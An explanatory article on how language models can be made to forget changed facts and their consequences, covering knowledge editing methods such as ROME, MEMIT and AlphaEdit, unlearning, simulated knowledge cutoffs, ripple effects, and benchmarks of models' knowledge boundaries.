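# Forgetting Changed Facts and Forgetting Their Consequences in Language Models

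## Changed facts, their consequences, and the ways to make a model forget

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. In the process it picks up facts, such as who holds an office, which club a footballer plays for, or when an event takes place. Some of these facts later stop being true. Developers and researchers may want a model to forget a fact because it is out of date, because a privacy law requires it, or because they want to test how well the model would have predicted an event whose outcome appeared in its training text. They can alter the model or instruct it to ignore everything after a certain date. Either way, the model may stop giving the fact when asked directly but still answer other questions as if the fact were true.

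*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of a user who tells a model that its knowledge ends in 2018, then asks what year the Tokyo Olympics take place. The right answer is 2020, which was the published schedule in 2018. Someone who hadn't seen the schedule could have worked it out by counting four years on from the 2016 Games. But the model's training data also covers what happened next. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the International Olympic Committee (IOC) and the Japanese prime minister agreed to postpone the Games. The IOC's *Joint Statement from the International Olympic Committee* gave the new date as "beyond 2020 but not later than summer 2021", and the Games opened in July 2021. A model that answers 2021 is using knowledge of the pandemic's effects, which the question didn't mention and the instruction ruled out.

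The same statement kept the name "Tokyo 2020", which makes the example a little easier than it looks, because a model can get the scheduled year from the name without forecasting anything.

### Facts, weights and dates

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses the triple (Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami). For the Olympics, the triple is (Tokyo Games, year, 2021). To test whether a model holds a fact, researchers prompt it with the subject and relation in several wordings and check whether it supplies the object.

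A changed fact is a statement that was true until some date. Examples are "Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain" and "The Tokyo Games are due in 2020", which was true until March 2020. A plain subject-relation-object triple has no slot for a date, so two triples that give Messi different teams look like a contradiction even though they were true in different years.

A model's facts are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its weights alone, without help from the prompt, which is the text a user or developer supplies with a request. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a cutoff of September 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and April 2024 for Anthropic's Claude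 3.5 Sonnet. Training data this recent covers the pandemic and the delayed Games at length.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a paper about testing forecasts on past events, writes K(t) for all public knowledge up to time t and assumes that it only grows, so K(t₁) ⊆ K(t₂) whenever t₁ ≤ t₂. Each claim c that a model makes has a date τ(c), and the claim is temporal leakage if τ(c) > t_ref, where t_ref is the question's reference date. The claim that the Games take place in 2021 dates from March 2020 at the earliest, so it is temporal leakage in any answer to a question set in 2018.

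The assumption that K(t) only grows fits the Olympic case well. The postponement added a newer statement that overrides the old schedule, but the old schedule is still in the record. A model with a 2024 cutoff therefore has the material for the 2018 answer, and the difficulty is keeping the newer material out of it.

### Logical, compositional and causal consequences

A consequence is anything that should change when a fact changes. Cohen and colleagues call the set of other facts that should change after one edit its ripple effect, and its size varies widely. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum, the language of the city and many other facts, while giving the musician Prince one more sibling would change only a few facts about his family.

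Logical consequences follow from what a relation means. "Sibling" holds both ways, so if Tyka Nelson is Prince's sibling, we can conclude that Prince is Tyka Nelson's sibling without knowing anything else about either of them.

Inferring a compositional consequence of a changed fact requires another fact. When Messi left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami, he also moved from the French league to an American one, but inferring this requires knowing where Inter Miami plays. Researchers call a question that requires two or more facts a multi-hop question. "In which league does Messi play?" is one if answering it requires first identifying his team. Cohen and colleagues note that the move might also change Messi's country of residence. That change is likely but not certain, because a player's team determines his league but not where he lives.

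Causal consequences are more uncertain. Whether a virus leads to the postponement of the Olympics depends on how governments and sports officials respond, and they could have cancelled the Games or held them on time in empty stadiums. The postponement therefore can't be inferred from the meaning of "Olympics" or from any single fact that a reader could look up beforehand. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty of quantifying uncertain connections in general: learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of whether it is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much.

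Whether someone revises a consequence when its premise changes also depends on how they came to hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives an example in which Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that a Liberal member of parliament, Ms. Smith, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob infers the second from the first and a rule that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

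Two language models could both give 2021 as the year the Tokyo 2020 Olympics took place but reach that answer differently. One might store the year as a separate fact, while the other infers it from the original schedule and the pandemic. If both were made to forget the pandemic, only the second model would change its answer.

### Working forward and working backward

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts research on editing with research on thorough deletion. Editing research works forward from a changed fact to its consequences, while research on thorough deletion works backward from the fact to be deleted to the supporting facts that could bring it back.

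In the Olympic case, the forward task starts by removing the pandemic. Everything the pandemic affected then has to change too, so the Games return to 2020 and the stadiums are full again. In the backward task, the target is the year of the Games, 2021. A model that has forgotten only the year can still infer it from supporting facts, such as the date of the women's marathon, 7 August 2021.

Wang and colleagues call the forward direction "cause-to-effect" and the backward direction "effect-to-cause", but the labels fit loosely because supporting facts may be causes of the target, effects of it, or neither. The date of the marathon, for example, is evidence that the Games fell in 2021, not the cause. Similarly, in their own example from the Harry Potter novels, a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can infer it from the fact that they have the same parents.

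The two directions also require different work. Going forward requires new values, because "not 2021" doesn't answer a question about the year. Going backward requires no new values, but one has to find every way the old value could be recovered. The logic of belief revision has a separate operation for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines revision as adding a sentence while removing whatever would make the result inconsistent, and contraction as removing a sentence so that the remaining beliefs no longer imply it.

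### Four interventions

Knowledge editing changes a trained model's answer about one fact. As Hase and colleagues describe it, an editor takes a prompt such as "Beyoncé's latest album is" and adjusts the weights until the model completes it with the new title, hoping that related answers will change accordingly and unrelated ones will not. To get the 2018 answer about Tokyo, an editor would overwrite 2021 with 2020.

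Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer gives a chosen fact, without necessarily replacing it with another answer. Much of the demand comes from privacy and copyright rules, and retraining a whole model without the unwanted text is often too expensive. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) use the term "deep unlearning" for removing a fact so that it can no longer be inferred from the other facts the model retains.

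A simulated cutoff is an instruction in the prompt to answer as if the model knew nothing from after an earlier date. It does not change the model's weights. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) distinguishes implicit instructions, which describe a situation ("Assume today is May 1, 2009"), from explicit ones, which state a rule ("Use only information available before May 1, 2009").

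The remaining option is to train a point-in-time model, which sees only text from before the chosen date. Forecasters worked this way before language models. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* gives the example of a researcher who trains a stock-price predictor on data from 1960 to 2010 and tests it on data from 2010 to 2015. With a language model, each new cutoff date requires another training run on a different body of text.

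Li and colleagues name the two states that these last interventions aim for. True ignorance is the state of a model whose training stopped before an event's outcome, and simulated ignorance is the state a prompt tries to produce in a model that has already seen the outcome.

*TEMPO* (Zhang, 2026) explains why unlearning cannot replace a prompt instruction in backtesting, the practice of testing a forecasting method on past events. The same fact can be legitimate evidence at one cutoff date and a violation at another. For example, a model may use news of the Olympic postponement to answer a question set in January 2021, but not one set in 2018. Erasing that news from the model's weights would prevent the violation on the 2018 question but also remove legitimate evidence for the 2021 question.

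### Forgetting an event and supposing that it never happened

A model could date the Tokyo Games to 2020 by setting aside everything after 2018 and forecasting. It could also keep everything it has read, suppose that the pandemic never happened, and work out what would have followed. Both might pass for "forgetting the pandemic", and they give the same year for the Games but different results for other events.

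On 16 October 2019, before the pandemic, the IOC announced a plan to move the Olympic marathon and race walking from Tokyo to Sapporo, more than 800 kilometres to the north. The reason was heat, according to the IOC's *International Olympic Committee announces plans to move Olympic marathon and race walking*. A 2018 cutoff removes this plan, so a model with that cutoff should put the marathon in Tokyo. It might give a move a small probability, because heat had been a known concern since Tokyo's candidature in 2013. But the proposal surprised even the host city, and Yuriko Koike described it as abrupt in the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Governor Koike's comments regarding the IOC's announcement* (2019). In a world without the pandemic, the marathon would still have moved to Sapporo, because summer in Tokyo would have been just as hot.

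| Question | What happened | Knowledge ends in 2018 | Supposing no pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which year do the Games take place? | 2021 | 2020 | 2020 |
| Where do the marathons take place? | Sapporo | Tokyo | Sapporo |
| Does a pandemic break out before the Games? | Yes | Unknown, and unlikely | No, by assumption |

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, sets out a procedure for supposing otherwise. It starts from a model of how things in the world depend on one another, with an equation for each variable and a set of background conditions U that the equations take as given. The procedure then has three steps:

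1. Abduction: use all the evidence e about what actually happened to update the probabilities of the background conditions, from P(u) to P(u | e).
2. Action: replace the equation for the thing one is supposing, X, with a fixed value x.
3. Prediction: use the modified equations to compute the outcome Y.

For Tokyo, the evidence includes everything up to the present, including the heat and the IOC's concern about it. The action step sets the pandemic to "no", and the prediction step gives Games in 2020 with a marathon in Sapporo. Supposing means computing P(Y_x = y | e), where e is the full record. Forgetting means computing P(Y = y | K(2018)), which uses less evidence and leaves every equation unchanged. A pandemic is then still possible, with whatever small probability a careful forecaster would have given it in 2018. A point-in-time model from 2018 could also suppose that no pandemic will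 occur, but it could not keep the Sapporo decision, because that decision is not in its training data.

Pearl's paper begins with two sentences that show another reading. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". The first is an indicative conditional, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals describes as concerning what is actually the case. We evaluate it by holding Kennedy's death fixed and looking for another explanation, whereas for the second we go back to before the killing and leave open whether he dies.

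The same distinction applies to the Olympic example. If there was no pandemic, something else delayed the Games, because they did take place in 2021, but if there had been no pandemic, they would have taken place in 2020. Editing a model's weights so that it denies the pandemic does not specify which of these is meant. If the edited model still answers 2021, it may have failed to carry the change through, or it may have treated the edit as a correction about the real past, which would make 2021 a defensible answer. Hase and colleagues count this lack of context among the basic problems of editing, because the method supplies a statement without the conversation or source that would help a person interpret it.

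Even when the intended reading is clear, denying a fact often leaves its replacement open. Hase and colleagues ask where the British prime minister would live if no longer at 10 Downing Street. There are several candidates and little reason to prefer one. The Tokyo Games avoid this problem because a published schedule records what the organisers had planned, but most events have no such record. Forgetting also leaves answers open, because the right answer from the standpoint of 2018 is a forecast, to be judged by what was public then. For a share price or an election, a good forecast assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes.

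*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* treats forgetting an event and supposing it never happened as the same task. Its test prompts tell the model that its memory ends at a certain date, but its instructions for writing the causal questions call for the answer "assuming the disruption never happened". The difference doesn't affect the year of the Games, but for a question about where the marathon was held, it would determine whether Tokyo or Sapporo counted as correct.

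## The view that a fact is a stored entry that can be rewritten

Researchers who edit models usually think of facts as stored entries. On this view, a model gives 2021 as the year of the Tokyo Games because some of its weights map "Tokyo Games" to that year, and changing the answer means finding those weights and writing in another value. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers found considerable evidence that part of a model works like a lookup table and that one entry can be changed without changing the others.

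### Feed-forward layers as a memory

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. About two thirds of the weights are in the feed-forward parts, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that these parts act as a memory. Leaving out constants, a feed-forward layer computes

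FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

where x is the token's vector, K and V are matrices of weights, and f sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of K is a key, and multiplying x by a key gives a number that is large when the two match. That number determines how much of the corresponding row of V, the value, goes into the output.

To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer. They collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most, and graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. When the researchers turned each value into a ranking of likely next words, the top word matched the next word in the key's best example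 for at most about 3.5% of pairs. Random guessing would match 0.0004% of the time, so the values carry information about the next word, but most of them don't predict it correctly.

A fact also does not correspond to a single key-value pair. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's pairs, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every pair in it. The general account has lasted, though. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the pairs with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that researchers train to break a model's activity into readable features, and finds the pairs almost as easy to interpret.

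### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the point where a particular fact enters a model's computation. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle".

1. Clean run: the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers record its hidden state, meaning the vector at each token and layer.
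2. Corrupted run: they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses track of the subject and will probably get the city wrong.
3. Restored run: they repeat the corrupted run but put back one hidden state from the clean run, then let the computation continue.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored state carried the information needed to recall the fact. The size of the effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer shows where the information is.

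Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. The last token matters because the model processes text from left to right, so the whole name is available only at that point. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6.

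Meng and colleagues also restored states in the lowest layers while keeping the later feed-forward outputs corrupted. The restored states then lost their effect, so the information must pass through the middle feed-forward layers. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted made no such difference. They concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve a subject's properties as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention later copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

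### How ROME rewrites one entry

Tracing shows where a fact is while the model runs, but not how the weights supply it. Meng and colleagues tested how the weights do this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the second matrix of a single feed-forward layer, W, as the memory. A key is the whole pattern of activity that enters W at the end of the subject's name, and a value is the vector that comes out. An entry can therefore spread over thousands of the pairs that Geva and colleagues studied, so a fact can be stored as an entry even though no single pair holds it.

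To change the year of the Tokyo Games to 2020, ROME would proceed as follows:

1. Choose the key, k′. Run the model on short random openings followed by "the Tokyo Games", and average the activity that enters W at the last token of the name.
2. Choose the value, v′. Search for an output vector that makes the model answer "2020" but barely changes how it completes "The Tokyo Games is a", so that it still treats the Games as a sporting event.
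3. Change W so that it returns v′ for k′ and disturbs other entries as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K₀ and V₀ be the existing keys and values. ROME assumes that W is already the best fit between them, which means that WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ. We want a new matrix W′ that keeps the squared error ‖W′K₀ − V₀‖² as small as possible while satisfying W′k′ = v′ exactly. The standard method for minimising under a constraint, Lagrange multipliers, gives W′K₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ + Λk′ᵀ, where Λ is a column vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from this one, and writing C for K₀K₀ᵀ, leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk′ᵀ. Therefore

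W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ

and substituting this into W′k′ = v′ gives

Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / ((C⁻¹k′)ᵀk′).

The numerator is the difference between the value we want, v′, and the value W returned before, Wk′. ROME adds a rank-one matrix, meaning a column multiplied by a row. For any other key k, the output changes by (v′ − Wk′) times the ratio (k′ᵀC⁻¹k)/(k′ᵀC⁻¹k′). The output changes by much of that difference for keys that resemble k′ by this measure, and by almost none of it for dissimilar keys. Nobody can list all of a model's keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

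The derivation requires only a matrix, so the update isn't limited to transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to Mamba, a language model with a different design, on the grounds that any linear transformation can act as this kind of memory.

### Many edits at once

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng and some of the same co-authors followed it with MEMIT, which they describe in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). MEMIT spreads a change over several layers and can write in thousands of facts together, about 100 times as many as earlier methods. If K₁ holds the new keys and V₁ the values we want for them, the change to one layer's matrix is

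Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁.

R is again the difference between the wanted and current values. C₀ is the estimate of the old keys multiplied by a number λ. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that λ sets how much weight the update gives to preserving old entries relative to storing new ones. ROME matches its one new entry exactly, while MEMIT allows small errors on both new and old entries.

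Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove this trade-off by limiting the directions in which W can change. They took keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and looked for directions that these keys hardly use, which together form the null space. They then built a matrix P that keeps only the part of a change lying in those directions. Because PK₀ = 0, adding ΔP instead of Δ leaves the protected entries as they were:

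(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀.

Hardly any direction in a real model is completely unused, so AlphaEdit treats a direction as free when its eigenvalue, which measures how much the keys use it, is below 0.01. This makes the protection approximate. AlphaEdit also penalises changes that would disturb earlier edits.

### The three standard tests

Researchers usually judge an edit by three scores. Efficacy measures whether the model, when prompted with the edited statement, now gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generalisation measures the same for paraphrases, and specificity measures whether other facts have stayed as they were. For example, one edit by Meng and colleagues changes the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model should then describe Curie as a physician however the prompt is worded, but should still describe Robert Millikan as a physicist.

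Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, for these tests. It is harder than the older question set, zsRE, because its specificity prompts are about subjects similar to the edited one, where damage is most likely. An edit counts as effective if it makes the new answer more probable than the old one, so a model with no preference would score about 50.

The scores below are for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The AlphaEdit row comes from *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, in which Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the method with its published code and came within a point of the original scores for this model.

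| Editor | Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | Meng and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | One at a time | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | Meng and colleagues |
| ROME | One at a time | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | Meng and colleagues |
| ROME | 2,000 in sequence | 57.5 | 54.2 | 52.1 | Fang and colleagues |
| MEMIT | 2,000 in sequence | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | Fang and colleagues |
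| AlphaEdit | 2,000 in sequence | 99.8 | 96.1 | 75.7 | Suresh and Hariharan |

The contrast between ROME and fine-tuning is the best evidence that a model's facts can be changed one at a time. After a ROME edit, the model gives the new answer for nearly every wording, and specificity falls by about four points. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the new statement, also teaches the model the new answer, but the model then gives that answer for similar subjects too.

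Scores are worse after many edits. ROME's efficacy falls almost to chance. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that ROME and MEMIT both increasingly disturb neighbouring facts as edits accumulate and lose some of their own earlier edits, although MEMIT loses only about a third as many as ROME. AlphaEdit delayed these problems but did not prevent them. Suresh and Hariharan ran it to 10,000 edits and found that efficacy fell to about 49 by the 5,000th in all four models they tested. GPT-J then recovered to 97.8, which they could not explain. Meta's Llama 3 8B kept declining on other tasks, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from about 0.6 to 0.1. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the null space fills up.

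How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's architecture. In the same study, it scored 99.8 on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3 on Gemma-2-2B, probably because Gemma rescales each feed-forward output before adding it to the residual stream, which breaks the assumption that a change to W produces a proportional change in what the layer adds. Even models with high scores sometimes wrote incoherent text after editing. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this. The three scores don't reflect the incoherence because they only compare probabilities.

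The three tests also don't check whether a model gets the consequences of an edit right, where edited models do much worse, or whether it later contradicts the edit in a longer answer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* notes that even a statement and its reverse, such as "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", need separate edits. A defender of the store view can accept this, since a phone book sorted by name can't be searched by number either, but each entry is then narrower than what we would normally call a fact.

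### Rewriting an entry or overriding it

If ROME works by rewriting the stored entry, it should work best in the layer where tracing finds the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact, edited it at several layers, and compared the results.

Tracing was almost useless for choosing which layer to edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the strength of the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but editing layer 6 still changed them. The average success rate was above 96% in every layer tested except the last.

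Hase and colleagues then tried other tasks. One of them, lowering the probability of the true answer without supplying a new one, matters directly for forgetting. Across all the tasks and editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation than the choice of layer did, so knowing where a fact is hardly helped to erase it.

Defenders of the store view can reply that they should expect this. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own result: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A transformer builds information gradually across layers, so a strong enough signal written into one layer may outweigh what the others contribute. Tracing would still correctly identify the kind of component and the position in the sentence, because ROME works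 best on feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject.

The reply depends on the middle layers being roughly interchangeable, and the two papers cite conflicting evidence about this. Meng and colleagues rely on a finding that changing the order of layers has little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite a finding that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage.

The reply explains why an editor can write a fact into many places, but even if it succeeds, it gives up part of the original claim, because it implies that the old entry may survive elsewhere while the new one outweighs it. ROME's mathematics also supports this, since the method keeps the old matrix and adds a rank-one matrix to it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this addition can reveal which layer was edited, and that the edited matrix can reveal which relation was changed. An override is as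 good as a replacement for a user who only wants the current answer, but not for someone who needs the old fact gone.

### Old and new values side by side

An unedited model also has to hold more than one value for a changed fact, because its training text comes from different years. Most of that text is undated, so statements that name different teams for the same player appear to conflict. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, expected this to cause two problems. The model may average over the conflicting statements and have little confidence in either, and it may fail to learn facts from earlier periods, because the web has fewer old documents than recent ones.

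To fix this, they put the year in front of each training example, as in "year: 2014". If facts are stored entries, the year becomes part of the key. They trained versions of Google's T5 model on news from 2010 to 2018 and tested them on fill-in questions whose answers change over time. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the right answer. The dated version scored 29.6, and an otherwise identical undated version scored 28.1. A set of nine models, one for each year, scored 28.5 with about nine times as many weights.

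The average gain is small, but the date label can change individual answers. Given the year 2011 and asked who headed the United Kingdom's government, the undated model answered Theresa May, who became prime minister in 2016, while the dated model answered David Cameron. Dates also reduced forgetting during updates. When Dhingra and colleagues continued training on a mixture that included news from 2019, the undated model lost some of its older facts, but the dated model kept nearly all of them as long as the new articles made up no more than 60% of the mixture. A model can therefore learn a new value without overwriting the old one. *TiMoE* (2025) separates periods further by training a sub-model for each and switching off those later than the date in question. It was about 3% more accurate on time-sensitive questions than ordinary models of similar size.

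Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) report in *Does Time Have Its Place?* that models trained without date labels can also connect years with answers. They disabled parts of three models to see which parts the models relied on to recall facts that change over time, such as who was president of South Korea in a given year, and facts that don't, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit. Both kinds of fact depended on mostly the same feed-forward layers. A few attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, mattered only for the facts that change, and Park and colleagues call these temporal heads.

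Switching off two of these heads in Meta's Llama 2 lowered the average probability of the correct answer for a given date from 29.7% to 25.6%, but barely changed the average for unchanging facts, which went from 61.8% to 61.7%. Switching off one head in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini lowered the probability for dated answers more, from 35.4% to 26.0%. The models often switched to an answer from another year, such as an earlier or later president, so those answers were still available. Confusion was greatest around the years when the answer changed. The heads also responded, though less strongly, to indirect dates such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens".

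The heads can also be used to correct a wrong answer about a given year. One model wrongly named Vladimir Putin as Russia's president for a year when Dmitry Medvedev held the office. Park and colleagues recorded a temporal head's activity on prompts where the model had the year right and added it to the model's activity on the failing prompt. The model then answered "Dmitry Medvedev", with no change to its weights. The heads can't be the whole mechanism, because the models kept most of their accuracy on dated facts without them. Still, the results suggest that feed-forward layers supply the possible values and attention helps to select the one for the right year.

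This fits the store view, but it also suggests that ROME is poorly suited to changed facts. ROME averages its key over random prefixes so that the edit holds whatever text comes before the subject. That text can include a date, as in "In 2018, the Tokyo Games were due in", so the edit will probably apply to every year. This is fine for correcting an error, but after an edit that records Messi's move to Inter Miami, the model should still place him at Paris Saint-Germain in 2022.

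### Whether models know the dates of what they know

A model that holds values from different years might not need editing if it could identify which of its facts are later than a given date. Two 2026 benchmarks provide evidence on this. Both use financial facts because they were designed to make backtests of financial forecasts more reliable.

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured when models' knowledge actually ends. They wrote 9,000 multiple-choice questions about China and the United States, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Each question has four options and concerns something that first became public in that month. The models answered each question three times, without outside tools. The researchers then tested whether accuracy declined over time and fitted a curve that slopes down from a high level to a low one. They defined the boundary of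 a model's knowledge as the first month at the low level.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 |

Stated cutoffs are therefore a fair guide for some models and several months too early for others. A single date also doesn't show how gradual the change can be. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its overall boundary. The boundary also varied by topic, from March 2026 for questions about market movements to August 2026 for economic and policy news. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol recalled companies' quarterly earnings 87% of the time for results released before its decline began and 31% for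 those released after its boundary.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what models know with what they say they know, though its models were older. Its benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated American facts from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. One version of each question asks only for the value. Another offers every value twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once with a statement that it is guessing. To measure knowledge, Qian and colleagues removed facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, which left 1,340. They also weighted interest-rate decisions so that always answering "unchanged" would give no advantage. Chance accuracy was then about 27%.

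OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of these facts but reported knowing the answer for only 38% of the full set. Its reports were somewhat informative, since it was right about 95% of the facts it reported knowing, but it was also right about roughly 61% of those it reported not knowing. For example, it reported not knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly gave 55.51 dollars as a guess.

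GPT-5 may still have had some access to its own memory. Picking a share price from four options takes less knowledge than stating it to the cent, so a model with a faint memory might reasonably say that it doesn't know and still choose correctly. Llama 3.3 70B is harder to explain this way. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until early 2023, seven quarters later. That was closer to its developer's stated cutoff of December 2023 than to the end of what it could recall.

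Qian and colleagues also told the models to answer as if it were the last day of the month before the one in question. GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge dropped from 39% to 1%, but its answers still matched what had actually happened 75% of the time, compared with 76% without the instruction.

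## The view that a changed fact must carry its consequences with it

A model edited to show that Messi plays for Inter Miami could pass all three standard tests and still place him in the French league. Cohen and colleagues therefore argue that tests should also cover the facts that follow from an edit. On this view, an edit succeeds only if those facts change too.

### The ripple effect and its six criteria

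Cohen and colleagues represent a model's knowledge as a graph K of subject-relation-object triples (e, r, o). An edit δ replaces (e, r, o) with (e, r, o′). Its ripple effect, R(δ), is the set of triples that the model must then add, change or delete so that K describes the world after the edit. The size of that set, |R(δ)|, is the edit's severity. Edits to famous subjects are usually more severe because more facts are connected to them. An edit's effects can extend many steps through the graph, so the tests cover only facts within two steps of the edited subject or object.

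The table applies the six criteria to an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What the edited model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Apply the rules that a relation obeys | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | Combine the edit with facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
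| Compositionality II | Combine the edit with facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Give the same answer for the subject's other names | Prince Roger Nelson's siblings include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Keep other correct values of the same relation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Leave independent facts alone | Prince's mother is the same as before |

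Under compositionality I, changing Messi's team should also change his league, from the French one to the American one. In general, if an edit changes (e, r, o) to (e, r, o′), and the facts (o, r′, z) and (o′, r′, z′) hold, then (e, r∘r′, z) should become (e, r∘r′, z′), where r∘r′ means following r and then r′. In this example, r is "team" and r′ is "league".

Preservation and relation specificity check that an edit hasn't changed too much, while the other four criteria check that it has changed enough. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) explains that some later papers report preservation as "forgetfulness", its name in the released dataset. Despite this name, a high score means the model has kept the other values.

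"Ripple effect" also has a second, nearly opposite meaning. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) define it as damage to a model's memory of other facts, which an editor should eliminate completely. They found that edits mostly disturb facts whose internal representations resemble the edited fact's, even when the facts themselves are unrelated. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) also uses the term for unintended changes, although it cites Cohen and colleagues as the source. Under this second meaning, an ideal editor would change one fact and nothing else, but that editor would fail Cohen and colleagues' tests of logic and composition.

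### Scores on RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues turned the criteria into a benchmark called RippleEdits. The abstract gives its size as 5,000 edits, but the breakdown in the paper adds up to 4,000. Of these, 2,000 are true, recent facts that editors of the public database Wikidata added or modified in the months after July 2022. The researchers made the other 2,000 false by replacing the real object of a fact with another of the same type, such as Paris with London as the capital of France. Half of these false edits concern random subjects, and half concern popular ones with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. Each edit in the benchmark comes with about 19 to 27 test questions.

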